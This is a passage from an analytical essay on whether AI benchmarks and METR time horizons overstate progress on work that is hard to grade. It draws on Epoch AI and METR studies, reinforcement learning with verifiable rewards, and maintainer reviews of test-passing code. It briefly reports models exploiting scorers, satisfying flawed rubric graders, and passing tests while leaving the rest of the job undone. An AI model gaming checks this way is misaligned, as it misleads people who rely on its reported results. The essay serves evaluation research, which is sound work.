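One such change came with reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Scores have risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models.

Suppose, though, that only checkable work sped up, while hard-to-grade work kept improving at its old pace of 6 points a year. A judged benchmark released in 2025 might have scores only from recent models, so the fit would estimate the benchmark's slope entirely from the period when k was 6/14, or 0.43. A slope that would otherwise have been 0.2 would be 0.086. Scores would take about 2.3 years to climb from 20% to 80%, and the ECI would still show an acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year.

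A judged benchmark with scores from both periods would be more revealing. A single slope couldn't fit both values of k, so the newest models would tend to score lower than the ECI predicted. That misfit would be evidence that hard-to-grade work hadn't improved as fast as easily graded work. But detecting it requires a benchmark on which older models scored well above zero and newer ones still have room to improve, and few judged benchmarks have scores going back that far.

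Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, including straight lines and exponentials, and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics questions. On these, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. Epoch warns that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can easily verify answers and developers can use those checks in training. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

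The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though a program grades WeirdML too. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch says recent training hasn't focused on. If that explanation is right, progress depends on what developers train for as well as on how easy a task is to grade. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

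### How much a shallow benchmark counts

So far, k has been the same for every model that took a given benchmark. When k varies between models, benchmarks give different estimates of the same model's capability, and the fitted value falls somewhere between them. Shallow benchmarks usually have less influence on that value.

Small differences in capability are harder to detect on a shallow benchmark because they change the score less. Near a score of 50%, one index point changes the expected score by 5 percentage points if the slope α is 0.2, but by only 2.5 if α is 0.1. The 2025 method minimised squared errors, so a benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate is roughly proportional to the square of that change. Halving the slope therefore cuts the influence to about a quarter.

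Suppose a new model scores near 50% on nine checkable benchmarks with a slope of 0.2 and one judged benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The checkable scores imply a capability of 170, and the judged score implies 160. If each benchmark counted equally, the estimate would be 169. With these slopes, the judged benchmark has only 1/37 of the total weight, so the estimate is 169.7. Even if five of the ten benchmarks were judged, they would have just 20% of the weight, and the estimate would be 168 rather than the 165 that equal weighting would give.

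The current Bayesian method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Near the midpoint, doubling the noise cuts a benchmark's weight to about a quarter, as halving its slope does. A judged benchmark with half the usual slope and twice the usual noise would therefore count about one-sixteenth as much as a typical checkable one. This weighting makes sense for estimating a single shared ability precisely, and Epoch AI says it gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. It is less suitable for measuring average progress across all paid work, because slow improvement by models or disagreement among graders doesn't make a kind of work less important to the economy.

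However, a shallow benchmark remains informative over a wider range than a steep one. In the least-squares version of this example, the shallow benchmark has more influence on models more than about 11 points above or below the difficulty the two share. The effect depends on slope rather than on grading itself, so if models improved unusually fast at some judged task, its benchmark would be steep and would count for more.

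A new benchmark poses a different problem, because it has too few scores to give a good estimate of its slope. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that each benchmark's slope is probably similar to the others. It therefore treats hard-to-grade work as if it improved at an ordinary pace, and only more scores can correct that. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near the bottom, where the curve is almost flat.

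### Indices for a single domain

Computing a separate index for each kind of work and comparing the trends doesn't easily avoid these problems. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but says they can't be used to compare long-term progress between domains.

To produce the Math-ECI, Epoch keeps each mathematics benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates every model's capability from the mathematics scores alone. But the general fit has already adjusted those slopes for any difference in how fast skills improve. In the earlier example, it gave the benchmark a slope of αk and a difficulty of D/k, so solving the equation for capability gives C rather than kC. If mathematical ability had grown half as fast as everything else, the Math-ECI would still have risen at the same overall pace as the general index.

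A "judgment ECI" made this way would have the same flaw. Even if it contained only work graded by human experts, it could still rise 14 points a year because its slopes came from the general fit. The cyber index can't show the relative speed of cyber progress either, because although it starts from a fit that includes its extra benchmarks, the later steps are the same.

Domain indices can show whether a model is unusually good at something compared with other models. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page with dated summaries of its findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 in September 2026, a Math-ECI of 170 and a software index of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but reached 167 on software. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the same tendency across most generations of Claude, though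 the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Domain indices can also reveal a sudden jump in one field. But if one skill steadily improves faster than others in all developers' models, as easy grading might cause, the indices can't reveal it.

### Could one general ability make selection harmless?

The best defence of the ECI is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, not much higher than the 0.68 reported earlier for benchmarks in different categories. The ECI also predicts individual scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the fitted curves accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.81).

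If a single general ability drove all these results, choosing checkable benchmarks would do limited harm. The index would also rank models correctly on hard-to-grade work. An acceleration on the index would also occur in the other skill, because k would stay constant. If k were 0.5, an increase from 6 to 14 points a year on the index would mean an increase from 3 to 7 in the other skill, a factor of about 2.3 in both cases. So checkable tests could correctly show when progress on other work sped up, even if they misstated its speed.

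But the correlations don't reveal k. A general factor makes different skills move together, though not necessarily at the same speed.

The correlations also partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that when a benchmark has scores from models released years apart, nearly any other benchmark will rank those models similarly. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any benchmark. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test of whether one ability drives performance on all the benchmarks.

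Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal components analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weights to all the main benchmarks in the analysis, as a measure of general ability should. The second-largest component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at computer use and other agentic tasks but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls this component "Claudiness".

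This component seems to separate agentic work from other work more than it separates work graded by judgment from work a program can check. Two of the benchmarks with the highest weights on it, The Agent Company and OSUniverse, are among the four that probably use model graders. But OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment also have high weights, and programs check the results of both.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability helps with everything, so raising it improves a model on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and benchmarks rise together because developers work on all of them. Either world could produce the same correlations. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make Claude equally strong at mathematics. In a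 contingent world, k depends on where developers spend their effort, and would fall if they shifted that effort toward tasks with automatic rewards.

Some evidence also suggests that models generalise more broadly. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones. These results make it less likely that developers must pay for separate training for each new skill. But a program can check the answers in both tests.

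Larger samples of models also show a general factor that does not fully account for the results. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They tested how often statistical predictions gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Predictions based on one general factor did so 90% of the time, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95%. They also found that as models get larger, improvement on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. Many of the leaderboard's entries are modified copies of a few base models, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

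None of these analyses could easily detect a separate factor for hard-to-grade work, because principal component analysis finds variation that several benchmarks share. If only one benchmark tests story writing, variation specific to story writing will look much like noise, and adding more checkable benchmarks wouldn't change that.

### More than one axis

Human scores show more clearly why one axis isn't enough. Most people can solve most of the original ARC-AGI puzzles but do poorly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models from 2024 had the opposite pattern. In the ECI equation, a score above 50% means that the test-taker's capability, C, is greater than the benchmark's difficulty, D. If a person scores above 50% on ARC-AGI but not on GPQA, ARC-AGI must have the lower difficulty, but if a model has the reverse results, GPQA must. No choice of C, D and α fits both test-takers.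 The ECI avoids this contradiction by rating difficulty for AI models rather than for people.

A multi-axis version gives each test-taker several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and lets each benchmark weight them differently:

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d).

A four-axis version with human baselines separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge AI work on real freelance projects, falls on the same axis as SWE-Bench Pro, which is graded by software tests. This slightly supports the general-factor defence, because the two benchmarks are graded so differently. But only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits produced consistent axes only with extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill.

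Adding axes doesn't by itself let researchers compare how fast skills improve. If ability on the second axis grew half as fast as on the first, doubling its values and halving the benchmarks' weights on it would make the two speeds equal without changing any predicted score. Researchers could instead measure how many months models took to go from average to expert human performance on each axis, since those times don't depend on the units. This would require good human scores for judged work, which are expensive to collect.

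### The link to time horizons

METR's time horizon is a more natural unit than an index point. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scores could predict it. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models, then tested it on the rest. The resulting formula, which gives sensible values in minutes, is

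time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

C is in the paper's original units. GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 3 hours. On the held-out models, R² was 0.85. Eighteen individual benchmarks had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models in common. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

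This is good evidence that combining benchmarks gives a steadier measure than using one alone. It also makes the index easier to interpret, since 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the ECI. But it is a weak test for grading bias, because both series rise over time, which increases their correlation, and both depend mainly on tasks with automatic scoring. If models improved half as fast at hard-to-grade work, neither series would have to change, and R² could still be 0.85. A more useful test would compare the ECI with work that people had judged.

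Ho and colleagues also used the formula to forecast the time horizon. Their trend of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. If the trend continues, capability will reach about 4.4 in October 2028, and they estimate a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The 17 weeks in the forecast are probably 168-hour weeks rather than 40-hour working weeks. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives a time horizon of about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Rounding could explain the difference between 11 and 17, since an extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the time horizon by 45%. If the forecast does use 168-hour weeks, 17 of them contain about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

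So far, the index has risen faster than the forecast. If we use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to convert between the scales, a capability of 4.4 corresponds to an ECI of about 192, which is 42 points above GPT-5. By November 2026, 15 months into a 38-month period, Claude Fable 5.2 had covered 24 of those points, compared with about 17 at a steady pace. The conversion is approximate because Epoch has since changed its benchmarks and its statistical method. Epoch AI notes that METR's measure has saturated, so it can no longer provide a direct check.

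The forecast would be much lower for work on which models improved more slowly. Suppose the time horizon for hard-to-grade work was also 3 hours in August 2025, but its logarithm grew half as fast. By October 2028, it would be about 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks, instead of 2,900 hours. The ECI could follow the same path in both cases.

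## METR's time-horizon tasks and whether messier work improves more slowly

METR's time horizon avoids one of the ECI's problems because it is measured in a real unit, time. If models improved more slowly at some kind of work, the time horizon for that work would visibly grow more slowly. METR could therefore build one series for easily graded work and another for everything else, but it has mostly built the first. People still read its chart as covering more than easily graded work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that those who share it often mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

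Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They combined 66 software decisions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, and seven eight-hour machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers rated each task's length by the average time of the successful attempts. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had successfully timed. Each model then made about eight attempts per task, and the researchers fitted

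chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Task difficulty is based on how long people take, so unlike in the ECI, it doesn't depend on which models took the test. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

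### What automatic scoring rules out

A program determines the final score on every task. One task, for example, is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, and a program can time the tool to check the result. When scores are continuous, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring first among five differences between their tasks and real work. It restricts the form a solution can take, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. The other differences are that no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

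Requiring automatic scoring rules out more tasks as tasks get longer. A test can usually check whether a ten-minute bug fix worked, but a month-long project involves many trade-offs that nobody wrote down in advance. Kwa and colleagues say that realistic, difficult tasks often have success criteria complex enough to need manual grading. If METR added longer tasks but still scored them all automatically, it would have to choose increasingly unusual ones.

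METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and staff flag attempts that may have exploited the scorer instead of doing the task, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This review catches some false passes, but nobody judges whether the remaining work is good enough to use.

The 2025 paper includes one small experiment with human grading. The researchers took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one in two, and had the code's maintainers grade three models' solutions from 0 to 1. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.06, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.24 and o1 0.29. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

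The maintainers graded each attempt in an average of 3.5 minutes, while GDPval's experts needed an hour for each comparison. The maintainers' scores correlated at about 0.9. Contractors took 8 minutes per attempt, and their scores correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Human review can therefore be practical when the reviewers already know the project. But six tasks and three models from the same year are too few to show a trend.

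### Rating the tasks for messiness

To test whether the differences from real work mattered, two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. A task's score was the number of factors present.

| Concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Scoring and feedback | Scoring isn't purely automatic; the instructions leave some scoring criteria unclear; the model has no ready way to check its answer midway; the scorer checks for requirements that the instructions only imply |
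| Environment | It changes by itself; it is hard to reset; it allows irreversible mistakes; causes are hard to identify; a resource is limited; opponents exploit weak play |
| The work itself | It comes from real life; the situation is novel; the model must seek out information, coordinate in real time, modify its own tools, or improve its general abilities |

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

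Messier tasks also tend to take longer, so Kwa and colleagues first predicted each task's success rate from its length. They then compared the messiness score with the difference between actual and predicted success. Relative to the prediction, success fell by about 8.1 percentage points with each additional point of messiness, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in that difference (R² = 0.251).

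The time-horizon equation can convert this penalty into task length. METR's average β, the slope in that equation, is about 0.6 per doubling of task length. Near a 50% success rate, doubling a task's length therefore lowers success by about 0.6 / 4, or 15 percentage points. One point of messiness lowers success by 8.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to 8.1 / 15 = 0.54 of a doubling, or making the task 1.45 times as long. If time horizons double every 207 days, models would need about 112 days of progress to make up for it.

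Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Models did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but showed no sign of improving more slowly on them or reaching a plateau.

This is the paper's most direct test of whether AI improves more slowly on messier work, but it provides little evidence about hard-to-grade work. One of the factors is "not purely automatic scoring", yet according to the paper, every task is automatically scored. The factor's definition partly explains the contradiction, because it covers tasks with rules that the scoring program doesn't enforce, such as a ban on reverse engineering. But it also covers tasks with instructions for manual scoring, which are harder to reconcile with that claim. Either way, the comparison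 is mostly between cleaner and messier tasks that a program can score.

Another limitation is that 20 of the 28 months analyzed came before the first reasoning models. If training on checkable answers opened a gap between easily graded work and other work, most of that gap would have appeared after the period ended.

Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal growth in the time horizon. If the messier half rose from 5% to 45% and the cleaner half from 45% to 85%, both would gain 40 points. But with β at 0.6, the messier half's gain would represent about 4.6 doublings of the time horizon and the cleaner half's only 3.2, so the messier half would have improved faster.

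The size of the messiness penalty is also uncertain. Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for current models, which could exaggerate the penalty and make it a poor guide to later models. People can also misjudge what makes a task hard for AI. In one experiment, the researchers gave files meaningless names and told the model less about which document to search for. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", failed to find them because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The vaguer instructions led it to search more widely.

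### Time horizons in other domains

METR later compared types of work that differ much more than the two halves of its suite. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks, METR's own tasks, and records of Tesla's driver-assistance system. The scoring methods below are the usual ones for these benchmarks.

| Domain | Doubling time | Usual scoring |
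|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics and science questions | 2–6 months | Software tests or stored answers |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | Similar to software and reasoning | Mostly programs that check the result |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | Stored answers |
| Tesla self-driving | About 20 months | Drivers, who take control when necessary |

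Models' time horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software and reasoning tasks. Their horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but again grew at a similar rate. This shows that progress extends beyond code and mathematics, but not that it extends to work that is hard to grade, because all these benchmarks are scored mostly automatically.

Tesla's self-driving system was the only entry that wasn't a benchmark, and it improved the most slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. Difficulty of grading is unlikely to explain the slow improvement, because takeovers are frequent and easy to detect. The reason may instead be that driving requires very high reliability, or that Tesla's system isn't one of the language models that took the other tests. METR adds that Waymo, a rival developer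 of self-driving cars, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

The estimates for the other domains are rough too. For many benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it had to assume that β was 0.6. Many of the human times were also estimates. Those for the MATH benchmark came from one researcher, Thomas Kwa, who timed 28 of his own attempts.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take humans can change the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. But the SWE-bench times were annotators' estimates. For the easiest group of tasks, the midpoint of the estimates was 3.9 minutes, while METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. If easy tasks appear shorter than they are, weaker models' time horizons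 will be too low and later progress will look too fast. Researchers therefore can't reliably detect even a twofold difference in the rate of progress between domains unless they measure human times in the same way.

METR expects real tasks to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks because benchmark tasks typically cost little to run and score, which lets developers readily use reinforcement learning to raise scores on them. METR doesn't know whether AI performance on real tasks lags by a constant factor or improves at a different rate. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly require skills that these benchmarks don't test.

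### The suite runs out of long tasks

During 2025, the best models' time horizons rose through the one-to-four-hour range. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks in its Time Horizon 1.1 update, but models soon outgrew those too.

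In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and she described the benchmark as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could still show that a model had passed 16 hours but not by how much.

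Below that ceiling, the overall growth rate is fairly robust to uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and rough estimates. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. It also kept the same scoring, so it doesn't rule out a bias from choosing tasks that can be graded automatically.

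A steady doubling time can also hide uneven progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but increased steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's 2025 estimates, the first version of GPT-4 Turbo had a time horizon of about 9 minutes, and o1, released a year later, had one of 39 minutes. Some of that fast growth may have come from crossing the range where difficulty barely rises.

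METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

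The update also included work that people had to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a large gap in performance between types of work in late 2026. They don't show how fast models are improving at judged work, because that requires results from earlier models on the same tasks. Even those results might not show progress on the evaluation designs, since a model whose designs are nearly useful could get the same zero as one whose designs are terrible.

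### Why checkable skills might improve faster

The main reason to expect a difference in speed is a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers start with problems that a program can score, such as mathematics questions with stored answers or code with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

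A common version of the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The variance in rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Training is therefore most informative on checkable tasks that the model can sometimes do, which many benchmark builders also look for.

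This method needs many grades. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems produce 160,000 attempts to grade. A program can grade them cheaply. If a person spent an hour on each at $50 an hour, grading would cost $8 million and take about 80 years of full-time work. Developers might also want to repeat the process many times.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, generalises from this. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, and reinforcement learning can exploit the difference. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese-language discussion of the essay, summarises Wei's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable it is, and AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. It also lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification:

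- There is an objectively right or wrong answer.
- Checking an answer takes only seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The reward is continuous, so it can rank answers from better to worse.

Automatically scored benchmarks usually meet at least the first three. If Wei is right, the tasks most likely to enter a benchmark are also the easiest to train models on. In the bias formula, p and r would then covary positively, and progress curves would be too steep.

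But a task's verifiability can change. Wei allows that people can make later answers easy to check by writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. A trainer can also check some answers that the model can't check while working. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition mathematics problems, where checking requires a stored answer. A model can learn from both, but only the coding tests let it detect errors during an attempt.

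A task that is easy to grade can still be hard to learn or do. Kwa and colleagues found that models had particular trouble with two METR tasks in which they had to guess a hidden function and each test of a guess used up a limited resource. METR's program could easily score the final answers, but the models got little feedback while they worked.

### Whether the gains spread

Reinforcement learning didn't immediately produce a dramatic speedup, even on checkable tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments that scaling it up could raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he estimated that the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and roughly 210 historically. That was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.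 Progress then sped up further. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November also works out to tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of that slowdown yet.

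How much this extra speed distorts progress curves depends on whether the gains carry over to other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. But in a controlled experiment using only mathematics data, models trained by reinforcement learning generalised well, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. This is evidence that rewards for checkable answers can teach broader skills, although many of the other tests, such as coding and science questions, also had checkable answers.

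Developers can also reward work that has no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on medical and science questions, using a language model to grade each response against a list of criteria specific to the question. Training on these rubric scores worked better than training on a simple overall rating. This makes grading affordable at the scale reinforcement learning needs. At the prices given earlier for short texts, checking 160,000 responses against 13 criteria each would cost between about $800 and $8,500, compared with $8 million for an hour of human review per response.

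Grades that are easy to produce help only if they reflect quality. A model trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the grader, even where the grader is wrong, and rubric scores can rank professional work quite differently than human experts do. Rubrics therefore weaken the link between how easy work is to grade and how fast models improve at it, but they don't remove it. They are least useful where experts can't say in advance what a good answer would contain, such as when choosing a new research direction.

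### A difference in level or in speed?

METR's growth rates give an idea of how large the gap could be if none of the faster progress on checkable work carried over to other work. Suppose time horizons grew threefold a year for all work until January 2024, after which they grew tenfold a year for checkable work and still threefold for everything else. The gap would widen by a factor of 3.3 every year, reaching about 27-fold by October 2026.

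Recent data from AI companies show gaps of roughly this size. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

But a constant penalty for messiness could also produce such a gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 0.54 of a doubling per messiness point, a task would need around nine more points than METR's average task, for a total of about 12.5. That is within the range Kwa and colleagues gave for writing a good research paper. The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation extrapolates well beyond the messiest task in the suite. Still, the size of the gap at one date can't show whether AI is improving more slowly on real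 work or whether that work has been harder for it all along.

Changes over time are more informative. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. This supports the view that models improve more slowly on messier work, but it covers only four months at one company, and the faster trend is an extrapolation. The mix of work may also have changed, since staff are likely to give models messier tasks as they improve. That would slow the growth of the internal time horizon even if models were improving just as quickly on any fixed set of tasks. To rule this out, researchers would have to give old and new models the same work and have people judge the results.

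## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

METR has made a comparison like this for code in two small studies. It took changes that AI models had written for open-source projects, scored them with software tests, and had people decide whether the projects could use them. Developers propose such changes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers review and either merge into the project or send back for more work. Because tests and people score the same code, differences between tasks can't explain a gap between the two scores.

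### Eighteen tasks and one model

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 15 tasks from the stdlib-js project and three from hypothesis. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and passed those tests on 38% of the tasks, give or take 19 points. That is roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would predict, so by the usual standard the tasks weren't especially hard.

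METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, leaving out any in which the agent had found the human solution online, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
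| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked, but little sign that the agent had done the rest of the job, such as writing documentation and tests. Agents that passed left these out about as often as agents that failed.

An attempt that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one. For attempts that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and the 26-minute average comes from only four attempts.

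Four rejections are also too few to show that maintainers would reject nearly all code that passes the tests. If maintainers would merge half of it, they would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time. Both projects are large and have strict standards, and the agent had no special instructions about house style. METR thought agents might do better on less demanding projects or with better prompts.

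### Five models and four maintainers

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. They recruited four active maintainers, who reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, or patches, for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the software-testing tool pytest. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches.

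The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any. This was generous, since every passing attempt in the August study had failed on that point. The tasks were also much smaller, with human solutions averaging 17 changed lines, compared with more than 500 in August.

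To find out how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them years earlier, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. Some of the disagreement was over finishing touches, since the reviewers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A model that wrote code as good as the original developers' would therefore get about 68%, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the reviewers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

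METR reports an average gap between test scores and merge rates of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%. Dividing by 0.68 raises the 23% to 34%, which is still far below 58%.

### Why the level gap is firm

The 24.2-point gap is about nine times its standard error of 2.7 points (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), so it is very unlikely to be a fluke. It also appears in each project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Even when METR lowered the bar and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable, scores were about half as high as the test scores.

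The adjustment adds some uncertainty that METR's error bars leave out. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, but the gap would disappear only if the true figure were about 39%. Reviewers may also have recognised some human patches, since these are already in the projects' code. If so, they probably accepted them a little too readily, and the real gap is somewhat smaller.

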